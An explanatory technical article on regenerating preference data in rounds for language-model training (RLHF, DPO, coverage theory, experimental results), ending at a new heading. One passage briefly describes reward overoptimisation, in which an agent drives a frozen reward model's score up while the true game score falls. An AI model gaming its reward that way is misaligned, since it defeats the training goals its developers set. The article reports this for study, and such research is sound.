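# Regenerating preference data in rounds as the model improves

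## How preference data are made and remade in rounds

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between its own answers. A person or a program reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a training algorithm uses many thousands of these choices to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers apply it after pretraining (the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text) and usually after supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which the model imitates good example answers. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

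Comparisons also go out of date, because the answers being compared normally come from the model in training, and that model writes different answers once training has changed it. Many developers therefore work in *rounds*. In each round, they sample answers from the current model, label them and train on the labels, and the next round starts from the resulting model.

A *prompt* is the text the model has to answer, and a *response* is one answer to it. The *generator* is the language model being trained, which also writes the responses (research papers call it the policy). A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The *labeller* decides which response is chosen. It may be a person, a language model acting as judge, or a *reward model*, which is a network that gives each response a numerical score.

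### From a comparison to a training signal

For example, a labeller compares two responses to a prompt that asks for one sentence on why ice floats. Response A says that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. Response B says that ice is cold and cold things weigh less. The labeller picks A.

Another labeller might not have. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their own researchers agreed with hired crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. The usual model of preferences is therefore probabilistic. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and it sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

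$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, labellers should pick A about 69% of the time.

A reward model estimates these scores from data. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of preference pairs, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ for a reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$. Training minimises

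$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the dataset. The loss falls as the chosen responses pull ahead of the rejected ones in score. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read.

The next step is reinforcement learning: the generator writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from human comparisons, the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

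$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the generator, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen *reference model*, typically the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the generator's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator close to responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps responses varied when the generator might otherwise settle on single high-scoring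 answers.

The optimum of this objective has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal generator is the reference model, reweighted by score. The reweighting can be fierce. Engineers at Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 when they aligned their Llama 3 models with the DPO method described next, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that value a score advantage of 0.8 multiplies the odds of response A over response B by $e^8$, or roughly 3,000. A response that the reference model never gives, on the other hand, stays at probability zero however good it is.

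Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula to skip the reward model. Solved for the score, it gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains involves only the generator and the reference model. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which response $y$ is likelier under the generator than under the reference model. The loss is then

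$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big].$$

Each step of training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the generator currently ranks the wrong way round. The method takes little compute because it needs no sampling during training, but its weakness is that no labeller compares the responses the generator learns to write along the way. *Insight-V++* (2026), a report on training models to reason about images, says that the offline pairs gradually diverge from what the model now produces, which weakens DPO, and that the remedy is several rounds of sampling and training.

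### One round, step by step

1. **Sample.** For each prompt, the current generator writes two or more responses. For the ice prompt, suppose these are A and B.
2. **Label.** The labeller picks the better of two responses, or scores several, in which case the highest and the lowest score often make the pair. A becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one.
3. **Assemble.** The new pairs join the old dataset or replace it.
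4. **Train.** Developers either fit a reward model to the pairs and run reinforcement learning against it, or apply the DPO loss directly.
5. **Promote.** The trained model becomes the generator for the next round.

After one such round, the generator seldom produces the claim that cold things weigh less. If it is asked about ice again, it might give two correct answers, one a sentence long and the other a paragraph. The labeller now has to weigh concision against detail, a comparison that did not come up in the first dataset.

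Almost every part of the loop can stay fixed or change between rounds, and published recipes differ on each. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which tests three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, reuses the same training prompts and draws new responses to them each round. The Llama 3 team instead made its prompts more complex as the model improved. Responses usually come from the newest model, though the Llama 3 team drew each pair of responses from two different models for diversity.

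*TPMM-DPO* uses the same reward model to label the data in every round, while some developers retrain theirs on each new batch. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the generator's own judgments as labels in every round. Developers may mix the new data with the old, as Anthropic did in 2022, or use the new data alone. Some continue training the last model each round, and others start again from an earlier one.

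Updating the reference model between rounds weakens the constraint that keeps the trained model close to the original. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trained a model to describe the features that other models compute internally, used two rounds of DPO and took the first-round model as the reference for the second. By the formula for the optimum, each such update multiplies in another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. If the scores stayed the same and every round reached its optimum, $T$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ would have the same effect as a single round with penalty $\beta/T$. *TPMM-DPO* compromises by merging the current model with its predecessors to form the next reference.

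### Between a fixed dataset and fully online training

Data from the current generator are *on-policy*, and data from an earlier or different model are *off-policy*. Training in rounds falls between *offline* training, which uses a single dataset throughout, and *online* reinforcement learning, which draws fresh responses for every update of the model's parameters. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this range with $s$, the number of parameter updates between one refresh of the generator and the next. Offline training has $s=\infty$ and online training has $s=1$.

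They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several settings on mathematics problems and ordinary user requests. A program checked the mathematics answers. A fixed reward model scored the responses to user requests, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. GRPO, in the last row of the table, is an online reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

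| Training by Lanchantin and colleagues | Updates between refreshes ($s$) | Correct on Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

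Refreshing the data at all mattered far more than how often it was done. On user requests, refreshing improved results by some 25 to 30 percentage points over offline DPO, with GPT-4 judging the final answers. In mathematics, the refreshed versions of DPO performed too similarly to tell apart. However, these schedules still refreshed the data much more often than most work in rounds. A run of 1,500 updates with $s=10$ refreshes its data about 150 times, while a typical multi-round project does so three to six times.

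Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, refreshed responses much less often than usual. They note that most training described as online reuses each batch of responses for several updates. A standard GRPO run of 4,096 updates refreshes its responses 1,024 times. Their run refreshed them four times and matched or beat the standard run's average accuracy on four of five models, in about two thirds of the time. Without special precautions, training on such old responses either levelled off early or collapsed midway. The tasks were mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a reward model that loses accuracy as the generator moves away from the reward model's training data.

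Cost is the main argument against refreshing the data constantly. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes on-policy reinforcement learning as expensive and often harder to stabilise than offline methods, because every cycle needs new responses and new evaluations. Human labellers can't judge new responses at every update, so rounds are the only way to keep their judgments current.

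### Where the practice came from

Bai and colleagues described "iterated online RLHF" in 2022. They had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of high-scoring examples, because the crowdworkers had compared mostly mediocre responses. So they deployed their best generator, collected comparisons of its output, mixed these with the existing data, and trained new reward models and then new generators. They repeated this cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks. The word "online" can mislead, because they trained a new model on each iteration rather than refreshing the data at every update.

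By the end they had three sets of helpfulness comparisons. About 44,000 came from the first assistant model, 52,000 from a version that drew several responses (most often 16) and showed the one its reward model scored highest, and 22,000 from models updated weekly. To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, they trained one model on the 44,000 early comparisons and another, with the same settings, on an equal number drawn evenly from the three sets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so including newer data worked better than using the same amount of older data alone. The test does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-several method, and the authors also suspected that their crowdworkers had improved over the months.

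*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's large-scale use of the method, with 14 weekly batches of human comparisons that grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, for a total of 1,418,091. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two different model variants, chose one, and rated how much better it was. Meta trained five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, so new data arrived more often than new models. Meta collected new comparisons before each tuning iteration because, the paper explains, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses from a model whose output it has not seen. As the models improved, a growing share of the pairs were near-ties.

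For Llama 3, a year later, Meta ran six rounds, each with new preference annotations, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. Meta had also tried online reinforcement learning, but found that DPO took less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

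In all three projects people supplied the preference labels. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed them from the loop. They began with the pretrained Llama 2 model of 70 billion parameters, $M_0$, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written example answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The result, $M_1$, could both respond and judge. Each round then went as follows:

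1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The current generator wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same generator graded each response from 0 to 5, with one point each for criteria such as relevance and clarity. It did so three times, and the average counted.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. Prompts on which the scores tied dropped out.
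5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model, which took over as writer and as judge.

The first round yielded 3,964 preference pairs and $M_2$, and the second yielded 6,942 pairs and $M_3$. With GPT-4 as the outside judge, $M_2$ won 55.5% of head-to-head comparisons with $M_1$ and lost 11.7%, and $M_3$ won 47.7% against $M_2$ and lost 12.5%. The models' grading also came to agree more closely with human rankings, whereas a frozen reward model could not have improved. The models did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. The authors took this as a sign that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expected the gains to saturate. Two rounds of preference training are too few to show what happens when a model keeps grading its own outputs.

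### Rounds in 2026

The fullest recent account of work in rounds also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team sampled conversations with the new model, had annotators compare responses, retrained the reward models and rebuilt part of the fine-tuning data. The next version then went through supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, and online reinforcement learning. An inner loop thus refreshes responses continuously against a frozen reward model, while an outer loop renews the reward model and the prompts with each version. In week-long controlled tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised user engagement, which was the team's declared goal but is narrower than quality.

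Some developers keep only the inner loop. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, leaves the responses and labels out of this training, and scores fresh responses with an open reward model. Others have dropped preference labels wherever a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using no reward model because programs can check the answers and noise from a reward model could overwhelm the training signal. In *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small reasoning model, preference training consists of one short DPO run before three stages of reinforcement learning.

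Checkable answers have thus replaced comparisons for some tasks. Developers still depend on comparisons, or on models trained from them, for tone, helpfulness and everything else that no program can verify. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that in production the RLHF pipeline is "rarely a single pass".

Three failures are common when preference data are regenerated in rounds. *Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the generator now produces, so the labels compare kinds of responses it no longer gives. A *feedback loop* arises when a bias in one round's output or labels, such as a preference for long answers, affects the next round's data and so persists or grows. *Mode collapse* occurs when the generator's probability concentrates on a few kinds of response, which leaves the labeller with fewer and fewer differences to compare.

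## Distribution shift: why old comparisons stop fitting the model

A mild preference can make a rare kind of answer common within a single round. Suppose that 1% of a generator's answers to some kind of question include a worked example, and that labellers prefer those answers to the others just over 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a worked example then adds about 0.42 to an answer's score. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a worked example by $e^{4.2}$, or about 67, which raises the share of answers that include one from 1% to about 40%.

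The comparisons collected before training stay as they were. If the two responses in a pair are independent samples, 10,000 pairs from each generator divide on average like this:

| Share of answers with a worked example | Pairs with none | Pairs with one | Pairs with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (old generator) | 9,801 | 198 | 1 |
| 40% (new generator) | 3,600 | 4,800 | 1,600 |

About 199 of the old pairs contain a worked example, compared with 6,400 of the new ones. In 198 of those old pairs, only one answer has a worked example, which is enough to establish that labellers like worked examples but shows very little about which ones they prefer. Only one old pair compares two worked examples, and 40% of the new generator's answers now have to be judged on how good their worked examples are.

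### What goes wrong in training

A reward model fitted to the old pairs still scores every new response, however unfamiliar the text. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trace the resulting error step by step in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on pairs sampled from generator $\pi$ is $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\phi)$.

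1. Developers fit the reward model to pairs from the first generator, $\pi_1$. With unlimited data they would reach $\phi^\circ$, the parameters with the lowest loss on that generator's responses.
2. Training turns $\pi_1$ into $\pi_i$, which writes different responses. The best parameters for these are $\phi^*$, which minimise $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}$.
3. By definition $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ)\ge\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$. Equality is certain only while the generator has not changed.
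4. Each further update relies on scores from $\phi^\circ$, so it generally pushes the generator in a slightly wrong direction, and more data from $\pi_1$ would not correct it.

The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for every generator, and training on unlimited data would find them. Real reward models only approximate human preferences, and training makes them most accurate on the responses that were common in their data. Real datasets are also finite, so even a reward model that could represent preferences exactly would learn little from a single comparison of two worked examples.

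*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early demonstration of overoptimisation in Atari games. The researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the true game score fell sharply.

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss covers only the responses in the dataset. In the example, 98% of the old pairs compare two answers without a worked example, so most of the training goes into ranking answers that the generator gives less and less often. The loss also constrains only the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the freed probability can go to responses that no labeller has seen. Repeated passes over the same pairs make this worse. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on user requests, one pass over the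 data took 32 updates, and refreshing the responses only every 100 updates, or about every three passes, made training too unstable to use.

One repair needs neither new responses nor new labels. *Importance weighting* gives each old pair a weight equal to how much likelier it is under the new generator:

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

In the example, a pair without worked examples gets a weight of 0.37, a pair with one gets 24, and the pair with two gets 1,600. The weighted dataset matches the new generator on average, but one labeller's judgment of one pair counts as 1,600 comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights heavily in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001.

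They retrained the reward model this way between stages of reinforcement learning, using a larger reward model in place of human judgment. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with three stages. Much of that gain may come from updating the reference model at each stage, which the method also does. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

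### Coverage

Weighting fails when the old generator almost never wrote the responses that matter. *Coverage* measures how serious that problem is. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define it through features of the responses. Let $f(x,y)$ be a list of $d$ numbers that describe response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\bar f_\pi(x)$ be its average over the responses that generator $\pi$ gives to $x$. The covariance matrix

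$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(f(x,y)-\bar f_\pi(x)\big)\big(f(x,y)-\bar f_\pi(x)\big)^{\!\top}\Big]$$

records how much the responses to a prompt differ from one another, and in which features. The coverage of a second generator $\pi'$ by $\pi$ is

$$C_{\pi\to\pi'}=\inf\{C>0:\;V(\pi')\preceq C\,V(\pi)\}.$$

This is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction of feature space, the responses of $\pi'$ vary at most $C$ times as much as those of $\pi$. A value of 1 is good and a large value is bad, although the name suggests the opposite.

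With a single feature, equal to 1 if the answer has a worked example and 0 otherwise, $V$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers with a worked example. The old generator has $V=0.0099$ and the new one has $V=0.24$, so the coverage is about 24. The table of pairs gives the same ratio (4,800 to 198). Coverage is how many times as many pairs the old generator would have to write to produce as many comparisons on that feature as the new one. With many features, coverage is the value for the worst-covered feature.

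### The coverage improvement principle

Kim and colleagues use this measure to explain why DPO in rounds beats DPO on a fixed dataset. In their version of the loop, each round trains only on its own $n$ fresh pairs, and the reference model stays fixed at the starting model $\pi_0$. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true scores. If the labeller has other preferences, the generator converges to those instead.
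- Every generator has the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top f(x,y)}$, and the ideal generator $\pi^*$ is one of them, with parameters $\theta^*$ no further than $R$ from those of the starting model.
- The responses of $\pi^*$ vary in every feature, so that comparisons between them can pin down every parameter.
- Coverage worsens with distance from the target in a regular way, which a mild convexity condition makes precise.

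Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of $\pi^*$ by any generator within distance $r$ of it. If the current generator is at distance $r_k$, then with high probability the next one is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\approx\;\text{const}\cdot\frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

A generator closer to the target covers it better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative, and the generator trained on that batch gets even closer. For large enough batches, the bound on the distance shrinks by a fixed factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the noise in one batch. The square of that floor is of order $R^2/n$, with a constant that depends on the number of features and $\beta$ and includes a logarithm.

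Kim and colleagues prove that for any method trained only on $n$ labelled pairs from the first model, $\pi_0$, there is a target for which the expected distance is at least of order $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, apart from a factor for the number of features. Such a method therefore needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach distance $\varepsilon$. Training in rounds needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C(R)$ pairs, whichever is larger.

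The gap can be large because coverage can grow exponentially with distance. If $R=7$, $C(R)=e^7\approx1{,}100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and we ignore constants and the remaining logarithms, the fixed dataset needs about 110,000 pairs, while five rounds of 4,900 need about 24,500 in total. Both numbers grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the goal becomes stricter, but only the fixed dataset's size is also multiplied by coverage. The lower bound describes a worst case, with one prompt and a starting model chosen to make the useful responses exponentially rare. An ordinary fine-tuned model may start with much better coverage, in which case rounds save less.

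The improvement can also fail to start if the batch is too small. Fifty pairs from the old generator contain 100 answers, and with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, none of them has a worked example. If exactly one does, it is labeled the worse answer in its pair about 40% of the time. DPO then makes worked examples even rarer, and the next batch is less likely to contain one. The theorem excludes such runs by requiring $n$ to exceed a threshold proportional to $C(R)$. Training on a fixed dataset has the same requirement.

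Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how fast coverage improves, the batches after the first can be smaller, except for a large final one. Kim and colleagues take this as a hint to collect most labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters. They also describe a way to choose comparisons in advance that removes the dependence on coverage.

### Fresh and stale data in experiments

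The same authors tested the principle on summarization with Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote two summaries per post and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. For comparison, they trained another copy for five epochs (full passes) on the first round's pairs. GPT-5-mini, a language model, then compared both models' summaries with the starting model's. Averaged over five runs, training in rounds brought large gains, while the copy trained on the fixed pairs levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

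The general chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared three rounds with three epochs. It measured performance with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as a judge to compare responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training by Kim and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.97 |
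| Fixed data, three epochs | 41.26 |
| Fresh data, round 1 | 39.83 |
| Fresh data, round 2 | 43.16 |
| Fresh data, round 3 | 45.44 |

Most of the improvement over the starting model came without rounds, and fresh data added about four points. The fixed-data model scored higher on three of the six other benchmarks, by one to two points on TruthfulQA and ARC and by 0.01 points on MMLU. Neither experiment matches the theorem's comparison exactly. The theorem is stated in terms of labelled pairs, but the model trained in rounds saw several times as many different pairs as the fixed-data model. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more labels.

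Other experiments hold the amount of data constant and change only which model wrote it. *CroCo* (2026) tunes multilingual models on their own responses, which improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. When EuroLLM was instead trained on pairs from another model, aya-3B, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. Earlier, *3D-Properties* (2024) had also found DPO most stable and effective when both responses came from the current model, and *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open post-training recipes, had found that adding the model's own responses improved on a dataset written entirely by other models.

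### When another model's responses work better

The rule has clear exceptions. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models from 2023 and 2024 for two rounds each, in every order of two data sources. The sources were UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from a pool of other models, and fresh responses from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both, so only the responses differed. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

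| Data in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses, UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own responses, own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

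Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training, always gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own responses in the first round. After that round, it gained far more from its own responses. Using its own responses in both rounds gave Zephyr its worst two-round result. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, barely improved with any of the training data.

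Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that seldom produces good responses first needs varied examples of what the labeller likes, while a model that already produces some good ones gains more from high-quality examples. They tested this on Zephyr by adding a third source, Llama-3's responses, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, the order reversed, with Llama-3's responses adding 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback adding 3.0. Zephyr's own responses added the most at that point, 12.5 points, so quality alone does not explain their advantage.

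They also propose a test for choosing the source that takes little compute. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the generator's responses with two from the outside dataset, and whichever source wins more often supplies the next round. Llama-3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, in line with the results. The test also identified the better source for two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. It failed for Zephyr after that model had trained for a round on its own responses. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but UltraFeedback improved the model more. And when the researchers replaced DPO with another loss and used the winning source, Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. A developer can use the test to choose a starting point, but still has to check the result.

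*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split with a much stronger outside model. Mistral-Base did better when trained on pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own pairs, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which were already instruction-tuned, did worse. This also qualifies the result in *CroCo*, where the outside responses came from a smaller model.

The benefit of using a model's own responses also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared one batch of a model's own responses with UltraFeedback's. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own responses gave higher win rates on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but lower ones on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Each category is only part of an 805-prompt benchmark, so the smaller differences are unreliable. An equal mixture of the two sources beat either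 alone at the same total number of pairs. With another starting model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the mixture reached a win rate of 20.6%, against 15.2% with the model's own responses and 14.2% with UltraFeedback.

This is consistent with the coverage theorem. The theorem's lower bound for a fixed dataset depends on how well the model that wrote the responses covers the target, whether or not that is the model being trained. A pool of stronger models can cover good answers better than a weak model does, but after a round or two of training, that model often covers them better than the pool. The theorem's batch threshold also supports starting with the pool's responses when the model is weak, because a model that almost never gives a good answer would need an impractically large first batch. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which developers generate one batch from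 the current model before training starts or resumes and mix it with existing data.

### How relabelling can help without new information

In the coverage theorem, every round brings new labels that reflect true preferences, but in many real pipelines developers train a reward model once on the original human comparisons and use it to label the responses in all later rounds. By the *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about something else. The reward model's labels are a processed form of the old comparisons, so they cannot add information about what people prefer. Training directly on the old comparisons should therefore work at least as well as training on the reward model's labels.

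*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if reward models and generators can express exactly the same set of preferences, and training always finds the optimum, then fitting a reward model and optimising against it leads to the same generator as fitting the generator directly. In the paper's summarization experiments, however, DPO on fresh responses labelled by the reward model beat DPO on the original pairs, with the same data, starting model and optimiser for both. It even improved a model that had already been trained with DPO on those pairs.

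They then tested possible explanations. Almost tripling the number of training examples by adding prompts made hardly any difference, which counts against the idea that redundant samples make the optimisation easier. The gain also remained when all the original comparisons came from one model, so it did not depend on the reward model having seen more varied data. They could not rule out the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule for judging takes fewer examples to learn, and training then only has to search among generators that are optimal under some simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the generator picked out the best summaries almost as well as one the same size as the generator.

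Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute the advantage to the form of the reward model. DPO stores preferences implicitly, in ratios between the probabilities of whole responses. A separate reward model uses a single small layer to turn its internal representation of a response into one number. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, from the same starting checkpoint. The separate model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit model could memorise all of them, while the separate model's accuracy on them stayed at chance, suggesting that its form keeps it from fitting noise.

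If so, a developer should get some of the benefit without generating new responses. A method called DP3O trains a separate preference model on the old pairs, then runs DPO on the same pairs with that model's probabilities blended into the labels. A pair that the preference model rates at 55 to 45 then affects training less than one rated at 95 to 5. In a controlled test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a larger reward model supplying the true preferences, average win rates were 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for three rounds of DPO on fresh responses. Training took 0.9, 1.6 and 2.7 hours, respectively.

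The paper calls the last two methods comparable, which overstates their similarity, since better labels on old responses closed only half of the gap. Fresh responses are the obvious explanation for the rest, but the rounds also trained on the best and worst of several candidate responses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh responses.

The inequality still holds, because it limits what an ideal learner could extract from the comparisons, and actual training extracts less. Relabelling can recover some of what DPO leaves unused, but only if the reward model has learned sound preferences. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, three rounds of DPO ended at 11.3%, far below the 37.6% of ordinary DPO, and each round was worse than the one before. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found that online training against a reward model learned only from the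 preference dataset barely improved on the starting model, while a strong outside reward model brought large gains. New judgments, from people or from a labeller with knowledge beyond the dataset, avoid this limit because they add information.

### The shift that regeneration creates

Regenerating responses keeps the data matched to the current model, but it also creates a mismatch between rounds, because each round's data come from a different distribution. If further training raises the share of responses with a worked example to 90%, a third batch of 10,000 pairs contains about 8,100 that compare two such responses and only about 100 that compare two without one. A reward model trained on that batch alone will learn little about plain answers, which used to make up nearly all the data. A reward model trained on all three batches fits a mixture of responses that no single version of the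 model produced.

In the theory, this second shift dies out if developers keep the original reference model. The target then stays fixed, so the generator changes less each round and successive batches become more alike. If developers instead take the latest model as the new reference each round and keep the same scores, the target keeps moving towards the single highest-scoring response. Kim and colleagues observed a mild version of this in REBEL, an existing method that updates its reference this way. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth, while a variant that corrects for the moving reference kept improving, to 44.1%, only about a point higher. Ackermann and colleagues, who retrained the reward model each time they moved the reference, found that moving it helped.

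Pooling data from several generators is also risky if a response's source predicts its label. *AIR* (2025) compared datasets with equal shares of the model's own responses and other models' responses. Performance fell substantially when all the chosen responses came from one source and all the rejected ones from the other, regardless of which source was chosen. The researchers suggest that the model then relies on superficial features that identify the source. A dataset in which both sources supplied chosen and rejected responses avoided the problem. The same problem could arise in a dataset built over rounds if the newer model's answers were nearly always chosen.

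## What makes a comparison informative, and why later rounds have fewer of them

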